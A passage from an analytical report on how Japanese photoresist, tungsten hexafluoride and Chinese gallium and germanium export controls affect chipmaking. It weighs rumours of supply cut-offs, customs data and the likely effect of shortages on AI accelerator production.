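| ArF, dry and immersion | 193 nm | 65 nm down to 7 nm | Very small; a few companies sell it |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 7 nm and below | Still in development |

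An advanced die needs several grades of photoresist, because a fab uses cheaper ones for the coarser layers. For China's AI accelerators, the critical grade is immersion ArF, which SMIC uses to print the finest layers of its 7-nanometre dies. Japan is strongest in EUV photoresist, with 95% of the market, compared with over 70% for all photoresist, according to TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025). But China has no EUV scanners in production use, so losing EUV photoresist would hardly affect its current chip output.

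The four largest Japanese makers, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, held 72.5% of the world photoresist market in 2021, according to research cited in The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2026). Their advantage is the thousands of formulas that customers have already tested. Huxiu notes that logic, DRAM and flash memory all need different ArF photoresists, and that different layers of the same chip may need different ones. A Chinese company that sells one ArF photoresist to SMIC has therefore replaced only one of many products.

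Jiangsu Nata, the Chinese company furthest along in ArF photoresist, had six approved products by 2025 and supplies an immersion type for 28-nanometre chips. Its photoresist sales in 2025 were just over 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, while Chinese chipmakers bought $771 million worth of photoresist in 2024. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese company, sells ArF photoresist to SMIC and the flash-memory maker YMTC. According to yam News, the resin and light-sensitive acid in ArF photoresist still come mostly from abroad, so Japan could also hurt these companies by withholding ingredients.

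### How long stocks could last

Photoresist has a shelf life of six to twelve months, according to a pseudonymous Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, who concludes that large-scale stockpiling is unrealistic. The reported size of Samsung's Belgian purchase, six to ten months' worth, is consistent with that limit. Gallium or a spare scanner part can be stored for years, but a fab has to keep replacing its photoresist as it expires, even if it never uses it.

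The effect of a cut-off would then depend mainly on whether a substitute already exists. Suppose a fab gets 90% of its ArF photoresist from Japan and has nine months of usable stock. If an existing Chinese or South Korean product passes the fab's tests in nine months, the fab loses no production, because it needs only 8.1 months of stock (0.9 × 9). If a supplier first has to develop the product, which takes up to two years according to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, the fab loses up to 12.6 months of production (0.9 × 24 − 9). A substitute probably already exists for the fab's oldest chips, but not for its 7-nanometre dies.

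According to another pseudonymous columnist quoted by Asia Times, Shin-Etsu stopped some deliveries to China in 2021 because of production problems, SMIC's efficiency fell by 20% and YMTC had to delay chip deliveries. If the account is right, it may be a small precedent, since even a temporary shortage from one supplier did noticeable damage.

China also has possible suppliers that South Korea lacked in 2019. South Korean companies such as Dongjin Semichem now make ArF photoresist for Samsung, and Huxiu expects that China could buy from them. Sales would depend on the South Korean government's approval and the companies' capacity, and Chinese fabs would still need to test each product.

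Huxiu also argues that Japan can't do without Chinese customers, who buy about a third of the world's photoresist and help pay for research. Losing them would worry the companies more than the government. If Japanese makers supply 70% of China's market, they would lose about $540 million a year, a small amount for a national economy. China could do Japan more harm by withholding minerals in retaliation.

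### Rumours of a cut-off

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, when Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that its military might respond to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Within two weeks, Chinese social media users were claiming that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped supplying photoresist. None of the three makes photoresist. Canon and Nikon sell lithography scanners, and Mitsubishi Chemical sells a photoresist ingredient. According to Asia Times, stock speculators appeared to be behind the claims, and shares of one company that investors associated with photoresist rose 46.5% in four trading days.

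The story nevertheless spread. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* treated the halt as real and discussed how SMIC's and CXMT's problems might help South Korea. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, reportedly denied the halt on 3 December.

More detailed reports at the end of June 2026 claimed that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped taking new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV photoresist and had withdrawn their engineers. Some posts added that Chinese fabs had only one or two months of stock left. Yam News traced the reports to unofficial media. Huxiu found no confirmation on the four companies' websites or in the Japanese and Chinese trade press. As of 22 July, it had not seen a new denial from the Japanese government either.

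A widely shared figure had China's imports of chip-grade photoresist from Japan falling by 95% in the first quarter, to 111.3 tonnes. That would mean that more than 2,000 tonnes had disappeared compared with the year before. Huxiu checked the Chinese customs data and found the following imports from Japan in 2026:

| January | February | March | April | May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,622 t | 1,495 t | 1,958 t | 1,910 t | 1,939 t | 8,924 t |

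Yam News gives a total of 21,100 tonnes for the same months, slightly up from a year earlier. Neither total shows a collapse, but the two can't both cover the same trade, and one may include other products or countries.

A halt limited to ArF photoresist is harder to rule out because the customs data do not separate photoresist by grade. A fab uses small amounts of expensive photoresist for its finest layers, so those imports could stop without much effect on the total weight. Yam News claims that new ArF orders fell almost to zero, but its source is a blog on an unofficial media channel.

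The same article says that Japan put ArF and EUV photoresist on its control list in November 2025 and lengthened reviews from 30 days to 90, but Huxiu finds no photoresist ban in any of Japan's rounds of chip controls since 2023. A licence requirement would not prove that Japan had cut off supply. CISTEC wrote in 2019 that Japanese companies already exported controlled goods to China under individual licences, which METI approved smoothly when it had no concerns.

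Production in China since then also makes a complete halt unlikely. If fabs had only one or two months' stock left in early July, they would have run out by September. Yet CXMT began mass-producing HBM3E in November, according to Morgan Stanley, and advanced DRAM requires ArF photoresist. Japan may have slowed some approvals, or fabs may have had more stock than the posts claimed. A partial halt early in 2026 might not affect production until 2027, because a fab with a year's stock would lose only part of its monthly supply.

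### China's deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane

The clearest restriction on this trade in 2026 came from China, the buyer, and concerned dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to deposit thin films of silicon and its compounds. Japan is the leading producer of the very pure kind that chips require. China began acting against Japanese supplies in January, a day or so after it restricted exports of dual-use items to Japan, according to DW's *China squeezes Japan on dual-use exports amid Taiwan spat* (2026). Its commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation, which examines whether foreign companies are selling at unfairly low prices.

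On 8 September China began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane to pay cash deposits of up to 99.2%, as ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reported. The measure applies to Shin-Etsu and Denal Silane, among others, and is provisional until a final ruling. Japan protested and promised to "respond appropriately" to protect its companies.

An importer of $100,000 worth of the gas may now have to deposit another $99,200 with Chinese customs. This gives Chinese makers of the gas a large price advantage and gives fabs a reason to test their products while the Japanese version is still available. China is unlikely to have done this if it feared losing the gas altogether. It may still depend on Japan for the purest grades, but fabs that need them can keep buying them at the higher price, which a Japanese export ban would prevent.

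## Gallium and germanium: China's controls since 2023

China's controls on gallium and germanium limit what foreign buyers can get from China, whereas its deposits on Japanese dichlorosilane make it harder for foreign suppliers to sell to Chinese fabs. Gallium goes mainly into compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. China makes almost all the world's new gallium and more than half its germanium, a far stronger position than Japan had in hydrogen fluoride.

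### By-products of aluminium, zinc and coal

Gallium and germanium are by-products of processing other materials. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. To make alumina, the raw material for aluminium, a refinery dissolves bauxite in caustic soda, and some of the gallium dissolves too. A plant attached to the refinery can then extract the gallium from the liquid with an ion-exchange resin. Germanium comes mainly from the residues of zinc smelters and from coal ash.

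Profitability, not a shortage of ore, limits how much gallium producers extract. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than 1 million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times the roughly 900 tonnes extracted in 2025.

A refinery might process a million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing 50 tonnes of gallium. If it could recover 40% of that, it would have 20 tonnes to sell, slightly more than the United States uses in a year. The gallium would bring in $5.5 million at $277 a kilogram, the average price of American imports in 2021, or $37 million at $1,850 a kilogram, the record price outside China in April 2026.

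For most of the 2010s, the price of gallium was too low for producers outside China. China raised its capacity from 140 tonnes a year in 2010 to about 600 in 2016, and a large surplus began in 2012, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2021). Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. China's capacity has since reached 1,600 tonnes a year, almost twice what the world uses.

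| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Alumina refining | Zinc smelting, coal ash |
| World production, 2022 | 638 t | 210 t |
| China's share | 99% | Nearly 60% |
| China's net exports, 2022 | 159 t | 35 t |
| Main producers elsewhere | Japan, Russia | Belgium, Canada, Russia |

The tonnages come from Nassar and colleagues' *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024). The figure for China's share of germanium comes from the consultancy Project Blue, as cited in the Mining.com article *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. All the gallium and germanium produced in 2022 was worth roughly $550 million at American and European prices, so China gives up very little revenue by withholding them.

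### How long it takes to replace China's supply

Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025 the Pentagon awarded $29.9 million to a company that plans to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste at a demonstration plant in Louisiana. American-funded projects at home and abroad will probably not reach full capacity before mid-2027, four years after China announced its controls, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, an article by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole for the think tank CSIS.

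A zinc smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee, shows why it is hard to rely on by-products. In 2024 its owner, Nyrstar, was considering a $150 million project that it believed could supply up to 80% of American demand for gallium and germanium. The smelter already recovered a germanium concentrate from local zinc ore. But the mine that supplied the ore suspended operations in November 2023, three months after China's controls began, and had not reopened by the end of 2025 (Tolcin, 2026, *Germanium*), even though the price of germanium had roughly tripled in the meantime.

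A larger source of germanium may be in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a new plant processes old smelter waste. Its operator announced in late 2023 that the plant could supply 30% of the world's germanium. Nassar and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether it had produced any.

### From licences to a ban, and back

On 3 July 2023 China announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. They had to tell the commerce ministry who the buyer was and what the metal was for. The ministry had issued its first licences by early October, Fastmarkets reported, and it approved most applications at first. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes the 2023 controls as largely a warning, meant to show what China could do while limiting the damage to the world economy.

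Even so, traders outside China had trouble rebuilding their stocks because the licences required a committed end user for each shipment, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025).

On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of HBM and more chipmaking tools, China's commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46. It banned exports of all dual-use items to American military users or for American military purposes. It also in principle barred exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond, and required stricter review of graphite exports to American buyers.

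China suspended the second article on 9 November 2025, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026. Three days before that, the ministry extended it to 27 January 2027, and a Chinese trade researcher told Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". An American buyer therefore faced these rules in December 2026:

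| Chinese rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Licence required for every export of either metal (2023) | In force |
| No dual-use exports to US military users or for military uses (2024) | In force |
| Licences for other US buyers refused in principle (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

The two governments described the truce differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for gallium, germanium and several other minerals, which it called "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". The Chinese announcement suspended only the second article of the 2024 rule, which had set a policy of refusal. It did not mention the licences required since 2023, and the suspension does not oblige officials to approve any.

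China stopped shipping both metals to Japan in early 2026, during the dispute over Taiwan that also led to the measures against Japanese dichlorosilane. Gallium exports resumed after four months, with 6,000 kilograms shipped in May, according to Chinese customs data reported in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026). Japan was the only country to receive Chinese gallium that month, and it was still not getting germanium.

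### What happened to exports

China's exports of germanium metal fell by about half in the first year of licensing and by more than half again under the American ban:

| Germanium metal | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's exports, January–September | 36.7 t | 18.8 t | 7.5 t |
| Average price in Europe, per kilogram | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |

In the first nine months of 2025, 28% of these exports went to Russia, 26% each to Belgium and Germany, and 18% to Japan. American imports of germanium metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, from 21 tonnes to 7. Imports of germanium dioxide, the form used for optical fibre, rose from 11 tonnes to 17, but Tolcin thinks buyers were buying before possible tariffs on Canadian goods took effect. Combined imports of the metal and dioxide fell by a quarter.

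Powers-Riggs and colleagues find that China's exports of unwrought gallium to all countries fell by 94% in 2025 and did not recover in the first months of 2026. *China approves first US gallium shipment since 2023, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with this: more than 15 tonnes exported in October 2025 alone. If 15 tonnes were 6% of the previous year's exports, China would have exported at least 250 tonnes in 2024, far more than the 159 tonnes that Nassar and colleagues estimate for 2022. The two reports may use different customs categories, or one of them may be wrong.

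They agree that trade has been small and erratic since then. In April 2026, while exports to Japan were halted, China exported 3 kilograms of gallium in total.

Chinese data show no exports of gallium metal to the United States since June 2023, but American data show regular arrivals from China until March 2025 and then a single shipment of about 3 kilograms that July. Some of the earlier metal may have travelled through another country, since American customs records goods by where they were made. In November 2026, around the time of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, China approved a shipment of less than one tonne to the United States, according to Reuters' sources.

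### Prices inside and outside China

The controls split the gallium market in two. The next table combines prices from several sources and for different grades. Ordinary gallium is 99.99% pure, and high-purity gallium is at least 99.9999% pure.

| Date | Market | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Inside China | $240 |
| October 2024 | Inside China | $420 |
| 2025 average | US imports | $580 |
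| April 2026 | Spot market outside China | $1,850 |
| May 2026 | High-purity gallium in Europe | About $2,350 |

The last price is from SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026). Powers-Riggs and colleagues write that prices within China held steady while the price outside more than tripled between the start of 2025 and April 2026. If the Chinese price was still near $420 per kilogram, anyone who got 100 kilograms out of China could sell it for about $143,000 more than inside the country.

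An American company reported in July 2025 that Chinese sellers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries to evade the controls. Chinese officials have cracked down, but small shipments are hard to find and can matter a great deal to a buyer. For example, a THAAD missile-defence battery needs only about 77 kilograms of gallium.

### Why American factories did not run out

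American companies reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, slightly more than the year before. At the end of both years they had about 3.4 tonnes in stock, or roughly two months' worth. American imports of the metal rose from 11 tonnes to 25, even though almost none came directly from China.

The gallium came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, according to Powers-Riggs and colleagues. Reuters also mentions Canada. Most of these countries produce little or no new gallium. They recycle scrap from making semiconductors, so their supply still depends on Chinese gallium bought earlier.

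Suppose recyclers can recover 60% of the gallium that enters a wafer factory. Each new kilogram then supports 2.5 kilograms of use in total, because 0.6 kilograms come back for a second round, 0.36 for a third, and so on (1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5). If no new metal arrives, each round is 40% smaller than the last. Recycling can therefore delay a shortage but cannot replace the Chinese supply indefinitely.

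Neo Performance Materials, the main recycler serving North America, has already reported that a lack of scrap was limiting its growth despite high prices and strong demand. The doubling of imports also overstates how much gallium American users could get. Companies such as Neo have plants in both Canada and the United States and probably send the same metal back and forth, so customs may count it each time it enters the United States.

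Imports of finished gallium arsenide wafers, by contrast, fell from 424 tonnes in 2022 to 110 in 2025. Most of the drop came in 2023, when the controls were in force for only five months, so weaker demand probably reduced imports more than export licensing did.

The American government had a strategic stockpile of germanium but none of gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by the United Nations University. Its plans for the 2025 budget year allowed it to sell up to 5 tonnes of germanium, about a third of the amount by which imports of the metal fell that year. It has since started a $12 billion stockpile programme called Project Vault, but Powers-Riggs and colleagues warn that large purchases during a shortage would push prices even higher.

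### Why supply did not recover after the truce

Powers-Riggs and colleagues consider four explanations. The commerce ministry may have a backlog of applications. It may worry that the gallium will end up in American weapons. China may want to give its own makers of gallium-based chips an advantage, or it may be keeping the metal scarce to gain leverage in negotiations.

A licensing backlog looks unlikely, because it would have delayed permits for European customers as well. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for the United States. AXT attributes this to its customers being "dual use", which supports the explanation about weapons.

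That cannot be the full explanation, however, because exports of raw gallium to almost every country all but stopped in early 2026. China may have feared that other countries would pass the metal on to the United States. It may also prefer to export wafers, which earn its companies more than raw metal does. The timing of the first American shipment, around a meeting between the two presidents, suggests that negotiations also played a part.

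### The USGS estimate of $3.4 billion

People who argue that the metals give China power over the United States often cite a USGS estimate that losing them would cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Nassar and colleagues obtained the figure from a model with two stages. The first works out how much metal would be left outside China and at what price:

S = R^0.40 − R^(−0.53)

S is the share of gallium supply outside China that is still missing after stocks have made up some of the loss, and R is the new price divided by the old one. The exponents are elasticities the researchers estimated from past data. If the price rises by 1%, producers outside China supply about 0.40% more and users buy about 0.53% less.

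If China stops all gallium exports, the price in the model rises to about 2.6 times its original level and users get 39.5% less metal. Putting that price into the formula gives S = 1.46 − 0.60 = 0.86, so users lose 86% of their supply at first. Producers outside China then make up more than half of that loss.

The second stage spreads the remaining shortage across 405 American industries, using national accounts for 2021. The model finds the pattern of production closest to the one before the shortage by minimising the squared changes in sales between industries, sales to final users and value added. No industry can exceed its capacity, and each must be able to get enough inputs from the others. If 10% of an industry's output contains gallium, the shortage directly affects only that 10%, though the industry can lose further sales if its customers cut production.

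Several assumptions affect the result:

- the shortage lasts up to a year;
- American supplies fall by the same percentage as everyone else's;
- companies that use the metal absorb the whole price rise themselves;
- any form of the metal can replace any other;
- customers do not switch to other products, for instance from optical fibre to wireless links.

The model also leaves out devices that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to the United States.

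| China stops all net exports of | Loss of US output (GDP) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The semiconductor industry bears 46.5% of the loss from gallium and more than 40% of the combined loss, according to USGS (2024). Higher prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss, and the rest comes from products that companies cannot make. The United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025, so the estimated loss is more than 20 times the value of these imports. The loss from gallium is still only 0.013% of GDP.

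The $3.4 billion figure comes from a model in which China stops selling to every country. The December 2024 ban applied only to the United States and left Canada, Germany and Japan free to buy, so the figure is not an estimate of what that ban cost, although news reports have used it that way.

Events since 2024 suggest that the model overestimated supply. It assumes that idle plants outside China will restart, although Nassar and colleagues warned that these plants might not be available immediately. Schnebele estimates that countries outside China had the capacity to produce about 120 tonnes of gallium in 2025 but produced only 9 tonnes, the same as in 2024. The price outside China also rose more than the model predicted for a complete halt.

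For germanium, the model predicted a price rise of 26%, partly because existing stocks could make up for the loss of 58% of China's exports. The European price in 2025 was about three times the 2023 price. With the model's demand elasticity of −0.245, a tripling of the price would mean a fall of about 24% in the amount users buy (1 − 3^(−0.245)), compared with 5.5% in the published result. Companies may have held on to their stocks in the hope of even higher prices, and growing demand may also have raised the price.

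The model's estimate for American gallium use was too pessimistic, since use did not fall in 2025. Companies spend so little on the metal that they can evidently withstand a year of high prices. If recyclers run short of scrap, the resulting gallium shortage could still do the kind of damage Nassar and colleagues describe.

### What each side suspended in November 2025

Under the truce, China also suspended controls on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials that it had announced on 9 October 2025. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, among other things. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department had announced on 29 September. Under this rule, any company at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the Entity List faces the same restrictions as its owners.

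The Affiliates Rule would close a large gap in the existing rules, which let an American toolmaker sell to an unlisted supplier without a licence even if two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 25% of it. Under the Affiliates Rule, the two stakes would add up to 55%, and the toolmaker would need a licence.

| Suspended measure | Original end of suspension | New end |
|---|---|---|
| China: controls of 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | January 2027 |
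| China: refusal of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| United States: Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

The two countries also suspended some tariffs and port fees. Other Chinese controls stayed in force, including the April 2025 controls on seven rare earths and earlier ones on tungsten and several other metals, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

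The Affiliates Rule was supposed to return automatically in November 2026. On 23 September, before Xi's visit to the White House, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then extended the suspension in a rule that took effect on 9 November. BIS gave no reason for choosing two months and did not change the Affiliates Rule, which could therefore return in January as written.

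### Did the metals win any concessions?

The order of events does not support the simplest version of the bargaining-power argument, in which China cut off metals that the United States needed and the United States gave up the Affiliates Rule to get them back. China's ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States had been in place for almost 11 months before the truce, and the United States did not withdraw the HBM controls that had prompted it during that time. Chinese negotiators asked for looser HBM controls in 2025, as Patel and colleagues reported, but did not get them.

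The rare-earth controls are a better explanation. The United States announced the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025, China answered with its new controls on 9 October, and by 31 October both governments had agreed to suspend these measures. The Chinese commerce ministry explicitly described the two suspensions as an exchange. It lifted the metals ban in a separate announcement on 9 November.

Rare earths remained the main point of dispute afterwards. Before the September 2026 summit, the *Financial Times* expected a fall in Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets to cause friction, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). American buyers received 512 tonnes of these magnets in August, 20% less than in July. By comparison, the US imported 25 tonnes of gallium in all of 2025.

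Rare earths were one of several issues in the talks, so the timing of the truce doesn't show how much they contributed to it. Trump had threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, American farmers wanted China to buy soybeans again, and both countries were charging each other's ships port fees. Any of these could have made a truce more attractive to either side.

Gallium and germanium probably had some value in the bargain, because the White House listed both among China's promises. American officials have also pressed China to release more of the minerals covered by the deal. But the promise of general licences did little for gallium buyers, who received no Chinese metal for at least a year afterwards. If the United States made a real concession in return for that promise, China has benefited from it while still withholding most of the gallium.

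American policy since then suggests that the threat of a metals ban does little to deter new controls. On 15 November 2026 BIS (2026) announced its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres. Nine days later, China still extended its suspension of the metals ban. It may have valued the truce more than retaliation, or seen no need to bring back the ban when it could leave licence applications unanswered.

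The metals could also lose value as a bargaining tool if China uses them too often. At $1,850 a kilogram, the hypothetical alumina refinery would earn almost seven times as much from gallium as in 2021, which makes a plant outside China easier to finance. But investors remember that China brought the price down in the 2010s. It has 700 tonnes of unused capacity, more than four times its 2022 exports, and could lower the price again as soon as the new plants open.

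## Whether mineral shortages reach AI chips

Gallium and germanium became scarce and expensive outside China, but accelerators contain very little of either. Gallium is mainly in the equipment around an accelerator. Germanium and tungsten are in the accelerator's dies, and rare earths are in the machines that make the dies.

### Gallium in power supplies and optical links

A data centre receives electricity at high voltage, but a logic die runs at about 1 volt. Power supplies lower the voltage in stages by rapidly switching the current on and off. In the earlier stages, gallium nitride transistors waste less energy than silicon ones. The last stage, next to the accelerator, usually uses silicon transistors.

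If each of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 needed 50 gallium nitride transistors, together they would require about 0.4 tonnes of gallium. Producers outside China made 9 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, and recyclers supplied an additional amount. The estimate assumes that a manufacturer grows a layer of gallium nitride 5 micrometres thick on a 200-millimetre silicon wafer and wastes four-fifths of the gallium. The layer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, so each wafer takes 4 grams. A wafer yields about 3,000 transistors, so each one takes 1.3 milligrams. A company that couldn't get these transistors could go back to silicon or use silicon carbide, though the replacements would usually be less efficient or larger.

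Gallium arsenide lasers send data between computers over short optical fibres. A 150-millimetre gallium arsenide wafer contains about 31 grams of gallium, worth $57 at the record price of April 2026. The wafer holds roughly 280,000 lasers a quarter of a millimetre across, so each contains about a tenth of a milligram of gallium.

Without these lasers, Nvidia could still make accelerators, but customers would have more trouble connecting them. Copper cables work within a rack, but longer links generally use indium phosphide lasers. China also restricts indium, and according to Pillsbury, exports of indium-related items have needed a Chinese licence since 2025.

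### Germanium in the transistors

Chipmakers grow silicon-germanium next to the channel of some transistors. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the material squeezes the channel and lets current flow faster. Making the newest transistors also requires silicon-germanium for the temporary layers between their silicon sheets. In both cases, a deposition tool forms the silicon-germanium from gases, including germane, a compound of germanium and hydrogen.

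A fab would have to redesign its process to do without germanium, but it needs very little. A 50-nanometre layer in which half the atoms are germanium would contain about 10 milligrams of it if the layer covered a whole 300-millimetre wafer, and real layers cover only part of the wafer. Even if 99% of the germanium in the gas were wasted, each wafer would need about 1 gram, worth about $4 at the average European price in 2025.

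At that rate, a million wafers would take 1 tonne, enough for 20 million accelerators at the earlier example of 20 per wafer. Countries outside China produced about 85 tonnes of germanium in 2022, so chipmakers would need only about 1% of that output. Turning the metal into very pure germane and getting a new supplier through a fab's tests would be harder than obtaining the metal.

Germanium also raises the refractive index of an optical fibre's core, which keeps the light inside, and it detects light in some optical chips. A shortage of fibre could delay the opening of a data centre, but it would not reduce the number of accelerators TSMC makes.

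### How tungsten gets into logic and memory

Tungsten is a more serious risk because fabs use it in both logic dies and memory. It connects transistors to the wiring above them and forms word lines, the wires that select memory cells. Fabs deposit it from tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆), a gas that reacts with hydrogen on the hot wafer:

WF₆ + 3H₂ → W + 6HF

Tungsten makes up about 62% of the gas by weight. A film 100 nanometres thick over a whole wafer contains 0.14 grams of tungsten, which takes 0.22 grams of gas. If only a quarter of the gas turns into film, a wafer with five such films uses about 4.4 grams of gas.

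Flash memory needs much more WF₆. TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200%* (2026) cites the Korean trade publication The Elec as reporting that a 200-layer chip typically takes around 200 deposition cycles. If each layer has a tungsten word line 25 nanometres thick, the wafer needs about ten times as much gas as the wafer with five films. HBM is made of DRAM dies, which have no such tall stack of word lines, but HBM makers buy the gas from the same suppliers as flash-memory makers.

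Over 80% of the world's tungsten metal comes from China, but South Korean and Japanese companies make much of the gas. The table combines figures from TrendForce and from the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research:

| Producer | Country | Tonnes of WF₆ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peric | China | 2,200 |
| SK Specialty | South Korea | 2,000 |
| Kanto Denka | Japan | 1,200–1,400 |
| Central Glass | Japan | About 1,000 |
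| Foosung | South Korea | 900 |

With its smaller producers, China can make about 4,500 tonnes a year.

### Japan loses its Chinese tungsten

China began requiring export licences for tungsten in February 2025. Its shipments to Japan fell sharply after it restricted dual-use exports there in January 2026. In June it placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*).

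TrendForce's *China’s Tungsten Carbide and Powder Exports to Japan Reportedly Drop to Zero* (2026) reports that Chinese customs data show no exports of either material to Japan from February to April. *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) cites a *Nikkei Asia* report that Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were half the 2025 monthly average. Both can be right if Japan was still receiving other forms of tungsten. The loss of powder matters most here because the gas is made from it.

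China also sent Japan no tungsten hexafluoride in February. Its exports of the gas to all countries were about 64 tonnes in the first two months of the year, 38.9% less than a year earlier, according to SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026). Chinese plants could make more than ten times that amount in two months.

In April Kanto Denka and Central Glass warned chipmakers about their supplies of tungsten hexafluoride, but reports differ on what they said. The Elec described a warning of possible disruption, while Global Semi Research writes that the companies told Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC that they would permanently stop making the gas on 1 July. According to TrendForce's *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026), the suppliers' stocks would last only until the middle of the year. Heinlein (2026) wrote in *Targeted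 cut*, published on 1 July, that the Japanese producers were shutting down.

The export curbs may not have been the only cause. In August 2025 a fire damaged a Kanto Denka plant that makes nitrogen trifluoride, a gas for cleaning chipmaking tools. Global Semi Research says the fire also disrupted Kanto Denka's production of tungsten hexafluoride.

By June, Chinese gas of 99.999% purity cost more than 1,700 yuan ($251) a kilogram, triple the price a year earlier. South Korea's SK Specialty and Foosung announced price increases of 70% to 90%. In Chinese customs data, the average price in April was $149.79 a kilogram, up 204% from March but only 28% from a year earlier, which implies that it had fallen from about $117 to $49 before the jump. These figures are harder to interpret because a change in the mix of grades or buyers could cause such swings.

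Even the higher price is trivial for a chipmaker. The 4.4 grams of gas used for the wafer cost about $1.10 at the June price, compared with 37 cents a year earlier.

### How large a tungsten hexafluoride shortage could be

The Shanghai news site chinastarmarket.cn, cited by TrendForce, puts world production at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year and the two Japanese companies' output at 2,000 to 2,200. Chipmakers use 7,000 to 8,000 tonnes. At the midpoints of these ranges, losing the Japanese supply would leave chipmakers with 6,400 of the 7,500 tonnes they need, a shortfall of about 15%. Across the full ranges, the shortfall could be anywhere from zero to more than a quarter.

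Building new capacity and qualifying it with customers typically takes 18 to 24 months. By the formula for lost output, sQ − I, chipmakers would lose no production in a 15% shortfall lasting that long if they began with about 2.6 to 3.5 months of stock. Without stock, they could lose the same number of months of production. Makers of accelerators and HBM would probably lose less than average, since they use only a few grams of gas per wafer and can easily outbid makers of cheaper chips for it.

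Chinese gas could fill much of the gap if China allowed the exports. Peric belongs to the Chinese shipbuilding group CSSC. According to TrendForce, CSSC's gas business already supplies TSMC and Samsung, so they would not have to test an entirely new supplier. But buying more from China would give Beijing a more direct way to cut them off later. Liang (2026), in *AI memory boom turns WF6 squeeze into an opening for CXMT*, sees an advantage for China's own memory makers, which can buy the gas at home.

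The alternative is to find another source of tungsten for the Japanese plants. They need roughly 1,300 tonnes a year to make 2,100 tonnes of gas, while the world mines about 80,000 tonnes. A plant in Towanda, Pennsylvania, processes 10% of the world's tungsten and is turning to South Korea and Rwanda for supplies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. plant that helps make smartphones and bullets finds new suppliers* (2026). Grudzinska's *Tungsten prices rally as China limits exports* (2026) reports that the plant's Austrian owner, Plansee, is largely independent of Chinese tungsten thanks to recycling and other sources.

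US exports of tungsten scrap had already risen to 2,183 tonnes in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025, and Japan was among the main buyers, according to Argus. But factories still have to turn the scrap into very pure powder before anyone can make the gas from it. The United States was also preparing to restrict scrap exports, which could reduce the supply to Japan, an ally that needs the metal.

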